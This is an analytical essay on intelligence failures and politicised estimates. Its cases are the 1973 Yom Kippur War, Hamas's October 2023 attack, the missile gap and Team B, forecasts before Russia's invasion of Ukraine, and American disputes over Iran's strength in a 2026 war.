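| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan said that Syria was ready to attack and that Egypt would probably join it | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| Days before the war | Egypt and Syria massed forces of unprecedented size at the front | An exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria |
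| Night of 4–5 October | The Soviet Union began evacuating its advisers' families | Zeira had no clear explanation but still rated war a "low probability" |
| Night of 5–6 October | Marwan said that both countries would attack on 6 October | Meir and Elazar acted on it, but Zeira still had doubts |

Hussein flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to warn Meir. He had just met Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, who asked whether Jordan would join an attack. Hussein also had a well-placed source in Syria. He gave no date, and Egypt and Syria may not have settled on one yet. Meir telephoned Dayan during the meeting, and the next day Dayan, Zeira and other officials dismissed the warning. Zusia Keniezer, the military intelligence analyst for Jordan, took the warning to mean war with both countries, but his superior, Aryeh Shalev, called him an "alarmist". Dayan nevertheless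 sent another armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, doubling the number of Israeli tanks there.

Egypt had held large exercises before, so the build-up at the canal could plausibly have been another one. But an Egyptian exercise could not explain why Soviet families were also leaving Syria. The Agranat Commission found that military intelligence first began to lose confidence in its view on Friday, 5 October, but its summaries still put the probability of war at "low" or even "lower than low".

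Marwan's warning reached Meir before dawn on Saturday. At a meeting soon after eight, Elazar asked to mobilise about 200,000 reservists. Dayan wanted 50,000 to 60,000 at first, partly because a full call-up might look like the start of an Israeli attack. According to minutes translated in the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), Zeira doubted even then that Sadat would attack. Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves but rejected his proposal to strike first. She later said a first strike would have put American aid at risk.

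By then it was too late for an orderly call-up. Reservists made up at least three-quarters of the army, and war plans assumed at least two days' warning. Military intelligence had written in 1972 that five or six days was much more likely. Commanders trusted that estimate, so they had no detailed plan for the regular army alone to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts. They also took Marwan's "towards evening" to mean six o'clock and lost another four hours.

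### What reached the prime minister

Dayan later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt" for the fighting qualities of the Arab armies. Zamir said of the Arabs, "we scorned them". Meir was less sure. In December 1972 she said of a possible war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." According to a history by the OSD Historical Office, part of the US Defense Department, she had worried for months, but Dayan and Zeira reassured her. She admitted knowing little about military matters, and only military intelligence gave her formal estimates. The Mossad collected information but had no authority to challenge those estimates.

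Analysts disagreed much more than Meir knew. On 5 October five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Their department issued a long list of warning signs that day, but its official estimate remained "low probability". Intelligence officers in the navy and at Northern Command, which defended the Golan, had also concluded that war was coming, but the country's leaders did not hear their assessments. The officer at Northern Command did not know about Hussein's visit. When Zeira, Dayan and Elazar all told Meir that war was unlikely, they were largely repeating the same estimate.

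Meir also consulted few of her ministers. Moshe Kol, the tourism minister, was one of several who had warned in December 1972 against judging the risk of war by logic alone. On 5 October, Meir called in only ministers who lived in Tel Aviv. Kol was an hour away, and he complained that he didn't hear until noon the next day that there might be a war, according to minutes published in the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

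Military intelligence had a way to test the conception but hardly used it. It had hidden battery-powered listening devices inside Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", to pick up signs of an attack. Zeira told the Agranat Commission that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Most historians say that he refused to switch them on earlier because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to put the devices at risk, but he disputed this. They ran for only a few hours, several days before the war, and picked up nothing unusual, which Israel's leaders took as further evidence that Egypt would not attack. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argued in The Middle East Journal that the leaders' faith in this technology misled them. The conception was also self-confirming, because officers who believed it saw little reason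 to turn on the equipment that might have refuted it.

### Rival explanations

The Agranat Commission blamed "obdurate adherence" to an obsolete conception, together with an unfounded promise of early warning and the misreading of the reports. It recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar, but found that Dayan had acted reasonably on his advisers' assessment and praised Meir's decision to mobilise. Elazar resigned, protesting that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards. Public anger at the commission's leniency towards the politicians helped bring down Meir's government.

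Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that leading intelligence officers had a strong need for closure, meaning that they wanted firm answers and disliked ambiguity. People with this trait tend to seize on an early answer and then stop considering others. The commission described Zeira as very self-confident and ready to act as the final arbiter. His personality helps explain why he held his view against most of his senior analysts, but not where the conception came from. His department had adopted it before he took over in October 1972, and Dayan and Elazar also relied on it.

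Other writers emphasise Egyptian and Syrian deception. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* reports that only Sadat and his war minister knew Egypt's plans before October, and that at most ten people knew Syria's. *Golda Meir* (2020), an opinion article in The Algemeiner, says an Israeli army investigation found that both countries had spread false information about how much they feared Israel. Some Egyptians and Israelis believe that Marwan was part of the deception, though most experts who have studied the evidence think he was a genuine agent. Deception was easier because the false reports matched what Israeli officers already believed. But deception could not hide the armies or the departing families, which is why Bar's *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (2025) treats 1973 as a misreading of ample information.

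Kipnis (2023) argues that the war was mainly a failure of policy. He cites the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, who told Meir afterwards that "the war could have been prevented". In December 1972 some ministers had suggested more flexible terms to reduce the danger of war. Meir said she wanted negotiations, but thought that every day Sadat and Hussein went without what they wanted "brings us closer to peace". Sadat drew the opposite conclusion from the deadlock. This account explains better than the others why Sadat went to war, but not why Israel failed to mobilise once the Arab armies had gathered. It is also hard to know whether he would have accepted any terms Israel might have offered.

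### The devil's advocates and 7 October 2023

After the war, military intelligence created a department, usually called the "devil's advocate", to argue against the agency's estimates. Since the mid-1980s, the department's head has reported directly to the chief of military intelligence. The Agranat Commission also recommended ending military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates. Analysts could still misjudge Egypt, now by being too suspicious. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin peace talks, military intelligence thought the visit might be part of a deception.

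Early in 2023 Israel's chief of military intelligence wrote in a book about his department that it had substantially absorbed the lessons of 1973. On 7 October that year Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for an attack like the one in October 2023 more than a year before it happened. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the roughly 40-page document described a rocket barrage, drones disabling border cameras and guns, and fighters crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise resembling the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza called the scenario "totally imaginative". The analyst did not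 say that an attack was imminent, or dispute the common view that Hamas's leader did not want a war.

The Israeli army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting. A military official told reporters that the army's worst case had been a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. The official also said that Hamas had come close to attacking three times before and then delayed. As in spring 1973, the lack of an attack did not rule out a plan to attack later.

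The devil's advocate department was still operating in 2023, and by then it reviewed how military intelligence reached its estimates as well as the estimates themselves. People had long disputed how much it improved the estimates, partly because officers can discount an objection from colleagues whose job is to object. Jervis had recommended using people who really believed the unpopular view, but that may not be enough either, since the colonel rejected the Unit 8200 analyst's warning even though she believed it.

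## Overestimates of Soviet and Russian military power

Governments have overestimated their rivals as well as underestimated them. American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and Israeli officers underestimated the Egyptian army. But in early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

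### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile, which could reach the United States. That autumn it launched the satellites Sputnik I and II. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), dates the missile gap controversy from that December, when American analysts judged in a special estimate that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later recalled that the forecasts peaked in the summer of 1958. He wrote that the Air Force and the CIA then expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade (quoted in Belfield, 2022, *Are you really in a race?*).

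In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental ballistic missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July but learned of only 15. In August the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, though it still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

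The agencies then disagreed about how fast the force would grow. The figures below come from Parkinson and Potter, from the CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which is the published text of the September 1961 estimate.

| Forecast of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
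|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force dissent, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
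| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

The Air Force's intelligence chief believed the Soviets wanted decisive superiority over the United States. Most other agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if they expected one.

In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch locations and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts could put this down to poor coverage, since American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But they had also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they could not explain why they saw no trace of either. Air Force officers thought that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

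High figures helped the Air Force argue for more weapons. Its generals publicly challenged President Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from senators including Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, who won the presidency in 1960. High figures also helped Khrushchev by making him look much stronger than he was. Low figures could be just as useful. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services, which would include the Army and Navy.

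Self-interest better explains why the estimates differed than why they were all too high. The CIA had no missiles or bombers to buy, but its missile forecast for mid-1961 was more than 35 times too high. Analysts assumed that the Soviets would deploy the rocket they kept testing. It was powerful and reliable, but it could not stay fueled for long, and each site needed a great deal of equipment. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

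A U-2 flight on 1 May 1960 might have cleared up much of the confusion, since its targets included two places where the Soviets were building launch sites. But the Soviets shot the plane down, and the flights over their country ended. In August a satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. By June the Army and Navy believed the Soviets had only "a few" launchers. Satellite photographs taken that summer showed two missile complexes, and none in many of the suspected areas.

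The estimate of 21 September contained a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. It also put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. The agencies' June estimate of that number had been about right, and they now thought the Soviets wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had previously assumed. The Soviet Union was therefore very dangerous to America's allies even though it had almost no missiles that could reach America.

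### Team B and the missing submarine detector

Photographs could refute the missile gap because they can show the launch sites that a missile force needs. Fifteen years later, a group of experts defended a belief that was much harder to check.

By 1976 critics were accusing the CIA of consistently underestimating Soviet weapons. George H. W. Bush, the agency's director, agreed to let a group of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, review the evidence behind its main estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Their report for the CIA, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The team had at most twelve weeks to write it.

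Team B accused the government's analysts of mirror-imaging. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B believed that the Soviets meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B's weakest argument concerned American missile submarines, which are safe only while they stay hidden. The official estimate was that the Soviets were unlikely to learn to find and track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways to detect submarines without using sound. It found the absence of a working system after so much effort "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the Americans had not recognised.

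Heavy spending is a reason to think that a system might exist, but failed research would explain the spending just as well. Failing to find a system is a reason to doubt that it exists. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that the Soviets have a secret system, and thinks that American intelligence would have a 40% chance of finding it. In 100 such cases, the Americans would find a system in 12, miss one in 18, and have none to find in 70. If they find nothing, the chance that a system exists falls to 18 in 88, or about 20%. Even if the Soviets could hide it perfectly, the chance would stay at 30% rather than rise.

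If finding a hidden system and failing to find one both count as support for the belief that it exists, no search result can count against that belief. Team B had a better argument when it objected to a confident ten-year forecast about research that Americans poorly understood. That was a good reason for the official analysts to be less certain, but it was not evidence of a hidden system.

Team B also made a testable forecast about the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The CIA and the Air Force disagreed about whether it could attack the United States. Team B expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 by early 1984. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, they had 235 that year, and just under 500 when production stopped in 1993.

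The Air Force put the Backfire bomber's range at about 10,000 kilometres, and the CIA put it at between 6,500 and 7,700. The true figure was about 6,800. Team B made no calculation of its own and argued that range hardly mattered because the Backfire could refuel in the air, as the American FB-111 bomber did on its planned missions. Team B had complained of mirror-imaging, but here it also assumed that the Soviets would act as the Americans did. The Soviets had few tanker aircraft and had practised refuelling only to a limited extent, and Team B itself acknowledged that both facts suggested missions closer to home.

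As with the missile gap, some of the pressure for a high figure came from the Air Force. McDonnell Douglas had analysed the Backfire for the CIA, and one of its engineers told the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that the Air Force's intelligence chief had threatened the company's fighter contract unless the team changed its numbers. The story rests on the engineer's word. But Sweetman and a colleague had reached numbers similar to the team's in the late 1970s, working from a grainy magazine photograph. They estimated that the plane carried 50 tonnes of fuel, and the plane's manufacturer later said 54.

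### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

Western intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine in February 2022, but they and most outside experts expected Russia to win quickly. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) examined 181 pieces of analysis, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media, and found that recognised experts on the Russian military were almost unanimous in this view. In January 2022 The Economist suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003, but Russian forces never took the city.

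In his foreword to the study, the historian Hew Strachan blames several assumptions. Analysts started from counts of troops and equipment, which gave Russia about 900,000 active soldiers to Ukraine's 209,000. But Russia had gathered only about 175,000 for the invasion, too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The counts also left out morale and what Ukrainian soldiers had learned from eight years of fighting in the east of their country. British officers who trained these soldiers had relevant knowledge, but the government filed their reports as routine military cooperation and did not share them at a higher level.

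Many analysts also expected Russia to open the war with "shock and awe", an overwhelming attack from the air. Strachan points out that this was American doctrine, and that it described the 2003 invasion of Iraq better than it described anything in Russian military thinking.

The experts' agreement made the forecast look more reliable than it was. In their Atlantic essay *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024), Cohen and O'Brien describe a small, insular field that rewarded consensus more than debate. Its members had studied the Russian army, but The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* reports that almost none were experts on Ukraine. Journalists kept returning to the same people, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024). Dissent came mostly from outside the field, such as from retired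 officers who had helped train the Ukrainians.

The forecast could have been self-fulfilling. Some analysts argued against sending Ukraine weapons because they expected it to lose before the weapons could make a difference. Cohen and O'Brien think such pessimism limited military aid before the invasion. If Ukraine had fallen, few people would have asked whether more weapons might have saved it.

Some specialists on the Russian military thought the criticism went too far. *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022) acknowledged that Russia's performance had shocked many of them but warned against simple conclusions about Russian power as a whole. Another writer in War on the Rocks argued that the first Russian war plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and the basic principle of having a single commander. Even analysts who knew the doctrine well could therefore have misjudged how Russia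 would fight. This partly excuses their error, but it does not explain why they paid so little attention to the Ukrainian army.

Cohen and O'Brien had been publicly criticising these experts since the spring of 2022, and they chose and sorted the 181 pieces themselves. Their collection is good evidence of what prominent analysts published but weaker evidence of how rare dissent was. Strachan also concedes that some pre-war predictions looked better by 2024.

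### Mistaken races and the choice of cases

Belfield argues that countries have repeatedly rushed to build dangerous weapons because they overrated a rival. Scientists joined the American atomic bomb project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but in June 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale programme. In the mid-1950s American analysts thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. It had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956, while the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when they assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded their own programme. President Nixon had already ended the American one. Belfield, who was worried about a future AI race with China, advises governments to make sure that a rival is racing before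 they begin racing themselves.

The September 1961 estimate gave 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, not exactly four missiles as Belfield writes, following Ellsberg. The figure of four launchers comes from later analysis. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which makes a similar case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says secrecy hid the truth for years, but the columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding in The Washington Post four days after the September estimate. Belfield acknowledges that the United States did not slow its missile programme when the gap disappeared, so correcting a false belief may not be enough to stop a race that the belief started.

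One reader objected that Belfield drew general lessons from two overestimates and mentioned the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb only in passing. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and could not show which error was more common, and hoped that someone would study the question. The missile gap and Ukraine disprove the claim that governments always underrate their rivals, but comparing these famous errors with the surprises of 1949 and 1973 cannot show which mistake governments usually make.

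Another reader suspected that the argument relied on hindsight, since the scientists of 1939 could not know what Hitler would decide and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Belfield largely agreed that the scientists were right to act on what they knew. A government can sensibly prepare for a threat it thinks is only 10% likely, but it makes a mistake if it then treats its preparations as evidence that the threat is more likely.

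### Whether one error led to the next

The shock of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 may have pushed American analysts towards the overestimates of the 1950s. The timing fits the bomber estimates, which were too high from 1954, the year after the Soviet thermonuclear test surprised the Americans again. The explanation fits the missile gap less well. Parkinson and Potter attribute that overestimate to the Soviet missile test, Sputnik, Khrushchev's boasts and a lack of information. The Army and the Air Force had also both accepted mid-1953 as the likeliest date for the first Soviet bomb, so the surprise should have affected them alike, yet in 1960 the Army's forecasts of Soviet missiles were less than a third of the Air Force's.

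The connection is clearer for Team B, because complaints about past underestimates led to the exercise. Some of the complaints were justified. In 1964 American analysts expected the Soviets to cut their force of medium-range bombers and tankers from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but the Soviets still had 650 in 1976. Choosing pessimists to review the next estimate made an overestimate more likely.

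Western opinion of the Russian army also swung before 2022. Strachan writes that NATO had dismissed it as corrupt and inefficient, then decided after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 that it had reformed. The reforms were real, but he thinks Western governments exaggerated them partly to win support for their own defence spending. Ukraine had hardly resisted in Crimea, so the success there was weak evidence of how the Russian army would perform against an enemy that fought back.

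Generally shifting forecasts towards alarm or calm helps only if the next rival resembles the last one. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was accurate because analysts had learned which missile the Soviets were waiting for and had photographs of the Soviet sites under construction.

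## Washington's view of Iranian strength in the 2026 war

In the Soviet and Israeli cases, intelligence officials made the mistaken forecasts and leaders mostly shared them. In 2026, American analysts disagreed with American leaders about Iran. Before the war, analysts thought bombing would probably not bring down Iran's government. During the war, they reported that Iran had kept most of its missiles, while President Trump said it had almost nothing left.

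### The war so far

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. Iran attacked American bases and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire halted the fighting in April, but Iran kept the strait closed and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. On 17 June Trump signed an interim deal. It required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell oil freely, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The deal broke down in July, when Iran attacked ships using a route near Oman and American forces struck Iran again.

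The war was still unresolved in early December. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reported that Trump said on 1 December he no longer needed an agreement. The blockade continued, and Iran threatened to stop its neighbours' oil exports too. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*, Gulf producers' exports in November were about 80% of the prewar level, and two-thirds of them passed through the strait in US-protected convoys.

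### What analysts expected before the war

The National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write joint judgements for the 18 American intelligence agencies, finished a classified report on Iran about a week before the war. Three people who knew its contents described it to The Washington Post, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Post's article as *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026). The analysts considered a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders and a broader one that also targeted its institutions. In both cases they expected the clerics and the military to follow their procedures for staying in power if Khamenei died. They thought the divided opposition was unlikely to take over.

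The Post reported the analysts' judgement on 7 March, the day before Iran's leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, so nobody could have adjusted the judgement to fit the succession. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) described the choice as a sign that the government would not step aside quickly, and the government was still in power nine months later. The analysts do not seem to have considered an American ground invasion or a Kurdish uprising, so their judgement covered only some of the ways the war could have gone.

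Other warnings were not reported until August, when The Wall Street Journal wrote that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had warned Trump days before he endorsed Israel's war aims. According to The Free Press Journal's *Trump was warned about Iran war risks before US strikes*, Gabbard said that killing Khamenei could produce a more hard-line government, and that Iran might close the strait and attack American troops and their partners. By August Iran had done both, so officials could easily have remembered the warnings as firmer than they were. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the CIA had described a hard-line successor as only one possibility.

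### Official claims and leaked figures

On 9 March Trump told CBS News that Iran had "nothing left in a military sense". A month later Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had "decimated" Iran's military. A New York Times article of 12 May, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), compared these claims with classified assessments from early May. The table adds statements and leaks from The Daily Beast's *Trump Melts Down as War Truths Exposed in Humiliating Intel Leak* and NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles*.

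| 2026 | Public statement | Leaked intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Hegseth: Iran's military is "combat-ineffective for years to come" | About half of Iran's missile launchers intact |
| May | Trump: Iran has no navy, air force, anti-aircraft weapons or radar | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of prewar missiles retained; access restored to 30 of 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz and about 90% of underground missile facilities |
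| November | Trump: "We won" | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, with production continuing |

All the figures in the right-hand column come from unnamed people. A few days before the Times, the Washington Post had published almost the same numbers, citing one American official who put them at 75% of launchers and 70% of missiles. Both newspapers may have been describing the same assessment, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that the figures are right.

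Other evidence does not depend on these leaks. Satellite images showed that Iran had cleared debris from the entrances to some underground sites, and it kept firing missiles. Israeli military officials separately estimated that it had more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. American officials had low confidence in the November figure, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many missiles it had before the war or how many it can assemble from stored parts. But even 1,500 would be a large arsenal. A former Pentagon official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* put that at more than half of the prewar stockpile.

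Part of the disagreement may come from whether the count covers all the missiles Iran owned or only those it could fire. The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so American forces often sealed the entrances to underground sites, leaving the missiles inside unusable until the tunnels were cleared. In March Iran may have been able to fire far fewer missiles than it owned, which would make Trump's claim less wrong than the May figures suggest. This does not excuse Hegseth's forecast that Iran would be ineffective for years. Less than a month later, assessments showed that Iran had regained access to most of its sites.

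Officials rejected the Times article. Olivia Wales, a White House spokesperson, repeated that Iran's military had been "crushed" and said the Iranian government knew its situation was not sustainable. Anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its forces, she said, was "either delusional or a mouthpiece" for its Revolutionary Guard. Joel Valdez, the acting Pentagon press secretary, accused the Times and others of serving as public relations agents for Iran to deny "a historic accomplishment". In the replies the newspaper printed, neither disputed a specific figure from the article.

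They had better grounds for saying Iran had suffered badly. The Times itself reported considerable damage to Iran's defences, many senior leaders dead and an economy under severe strain. The National Intelligence Council's judgement also did not contradict the official war aims. In March the White House listed these as destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, ending its support for allied armed groups, and keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon. Hegseth said regime change was not a goal. Trump was less consistent, since he also said he would like to see it and suggested he should help choose Iran's next leader.

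Iran could be much weaker and still very dangerous. Trump said all 159 ships in its navy had been sunk, but Iran could still threaten tankers with mines, drones and missiles launched from land. RUSI suggests that a government expecting trouble in the Strait of Hormuz might have attacked the Revolutionary Guard's small boats before the navy's larger ships.

Iranian consumer prices were 88.7% higher in October than a year earlier, and the US Treasury called the economy "decimated" in December. Trump maintained that economic pressure would eventually force Iran to submit, but he gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong however long Iran holds out.

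Leaders also have reasons to exaggerate in wartime, so these statements are weak evidence of what Trump believed. He complained that contrary reports gave Iran "false hope", which would be a reason to deny them even if they were true. His private remarks are stronger evidence. Ynetnews reports that he repeatedly asked aides why Iran had not surrendered despite the bombing, which suggests that he had expected it to. RUSI thinks that the easy American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had raised his hopes.

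### Why leaders put pressure on analysts

Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, uses domestic politics to explain why presidents would try to change intelligence estimates they could simply ignore. He defines politicisation as manipulating estimates so that they reflect what leaders want to do. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs to persuade others that it is right. Intelligence agencies are unusually persuasive because the public assumes they know secrets, so their support is valuable and their public disagreement is damaging. A leader who accepts contrary analysis after such a commitment also has to admit a mistake in front of opponents.

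Rovner distinguishes politicisation from neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the parts they like, and from excessive harmony, in which leaders and analysts stop challenging each other. Politicisation can be direct, when leaders reward or threaten analysts to change a conclusion, or indirect, when they only hint at what they want to hear. He compares pairs of cases, including the Ford administration's use of Team B and the American and British handling of intelligence before the 2003 Iraq war. He finds that domestic politics explains the pressure on analysts better than leaders' personalities or the agencies' structure.

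Lyndon Johnson's administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicised it. The Iran case may have followed the same order. In the week before the war, Trump could disregard the council's judgement with little political risk because it was secret. After 28 February he had a war to defend, and Republican lawmakers were warning that it would hurt the party in the midterm elections. Leaks then made the disagreement public. On 18 March, according to RUSI, intelligence chiefs testifying to Congress tried not to contradict the president directly but still to reflect the assessments they had given him. Rovner's model predicts this, because a leader in that position needs public support from the agencies more than private agreement. The same incentive could affect any policy a government has publicly committed to, including the Trump administration's policy on AI.

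### What an accusation of treason does to the next assessment

Trump responded to the Times article the day it appeared, writing that it was "virtual TREASON" to say that Iran was doing well militarily. Common Dreams' *Trump Cries 'Virtual Treason'* shows that he was accusing news organisations, not analysts. Three days later he told a Times reporter in person that the reporter's coverage was treason. But the newspaper's figures came from government analysts, who could see how the president regarded their conclusion.

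They also knew what had happened to other officials. In June 2025 a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months, though Trump had said they "obliterated" it. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. RUSI believes he lost it more because the assessment contradicted Trump than because it leaked. Gabbard had also dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council that year, after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelan immigrants.

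The 2025 assessment was preliminary, and its writers had limited confidence in it. Hegseth answered it by citing CIA, Israeli and international reports of severe damage, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. Analysts can check evidence of that kind, but an accusation of treason gives them a reason to keep quiet.

If analysts soften bad news, a leader can rely less on their good news. Suppose a president thinks Iran is equally likely to be weak or strong, and analysts judge this correctly 80% of the time. A report that Iran is weak should raise the president's belief that it is weak from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that fear leads analysts to change half of their reports of Iranian strength into reports of weakness. They will then report weakness 90% of the time when Iran is weak, but also 60% of the time when it is strong. The same report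 should now raise the president's belief only to 60%, but a president who does not notice the change will still be 80% sure.

There is no clear sign that anyone has toned down intelligence assessments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that analysts concluded in July that American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. The November missile estimate was also unwelcome. But these assessments became news because they contradicted the president. A toned-down assessment would be much less likely to leak, so the public record can't show how many there were.

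### Whether the analysts or the president failed

In Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, retired CIA executive Brian O'Neill argues that the Iran war was a failure of decision-making, not intelligence. He writes that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in early February and argued that the allies could quickly shatter Iran's forces and perhaps its government. Trump's own advisers were doubtful. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the prospect of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with a swear word. O'Neill calls what followed "permission capture", in which a president receives good intelligence but prefers whoever makes action sound easy.

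O'Neill rejects the more forgiving view that Trump made a defensible judgement on contested evidence and it turned out badly. His reason is that most of the senior security officials dismissed the prospect of regime change without hedging. Their view is strong evidence against expecting the government to fall, but weaker evidence against the war itself, since a president could have agreed with them and still wanted to destroy Iran's missiles. According to O'Neill, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, explained the risks and made no recommendation.

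The leaks may also make the analysts seem more accurate than they were, because officials have more reason to leak a warning that came true than one that did not. The Times concluded that both Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage American forces could do to the missile sites, so some of the error began below the president.

Critics of the intelligence agencies think presidents have good reason to distrust them. Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* argues that analysts changed a definition in their 2007 estimate so they could conclude that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, because they wanted to stop President George W. Bush from using their work to support a policy they opposed. The agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was badly flawed, and in 2022 they expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly, so a leader who followed every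 confident American estimate would have made serious mistakes.

A poor record is a good reason to give an estimate less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Even if Trump had ignored the council's judgement, he would still have needed grounds for thinking that bombing would topple the government. Netanyahu's forecast deserved the same scrutiny as the council's, especially since Israel had its own interest in the war. *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* (O'Neill, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended the earlier strikes on Iran in June 2025 by saying he trusted Trump's "instincts" as much as the intelligence agencies. Justifying equal trust would require a record of how often those instincts had been right.

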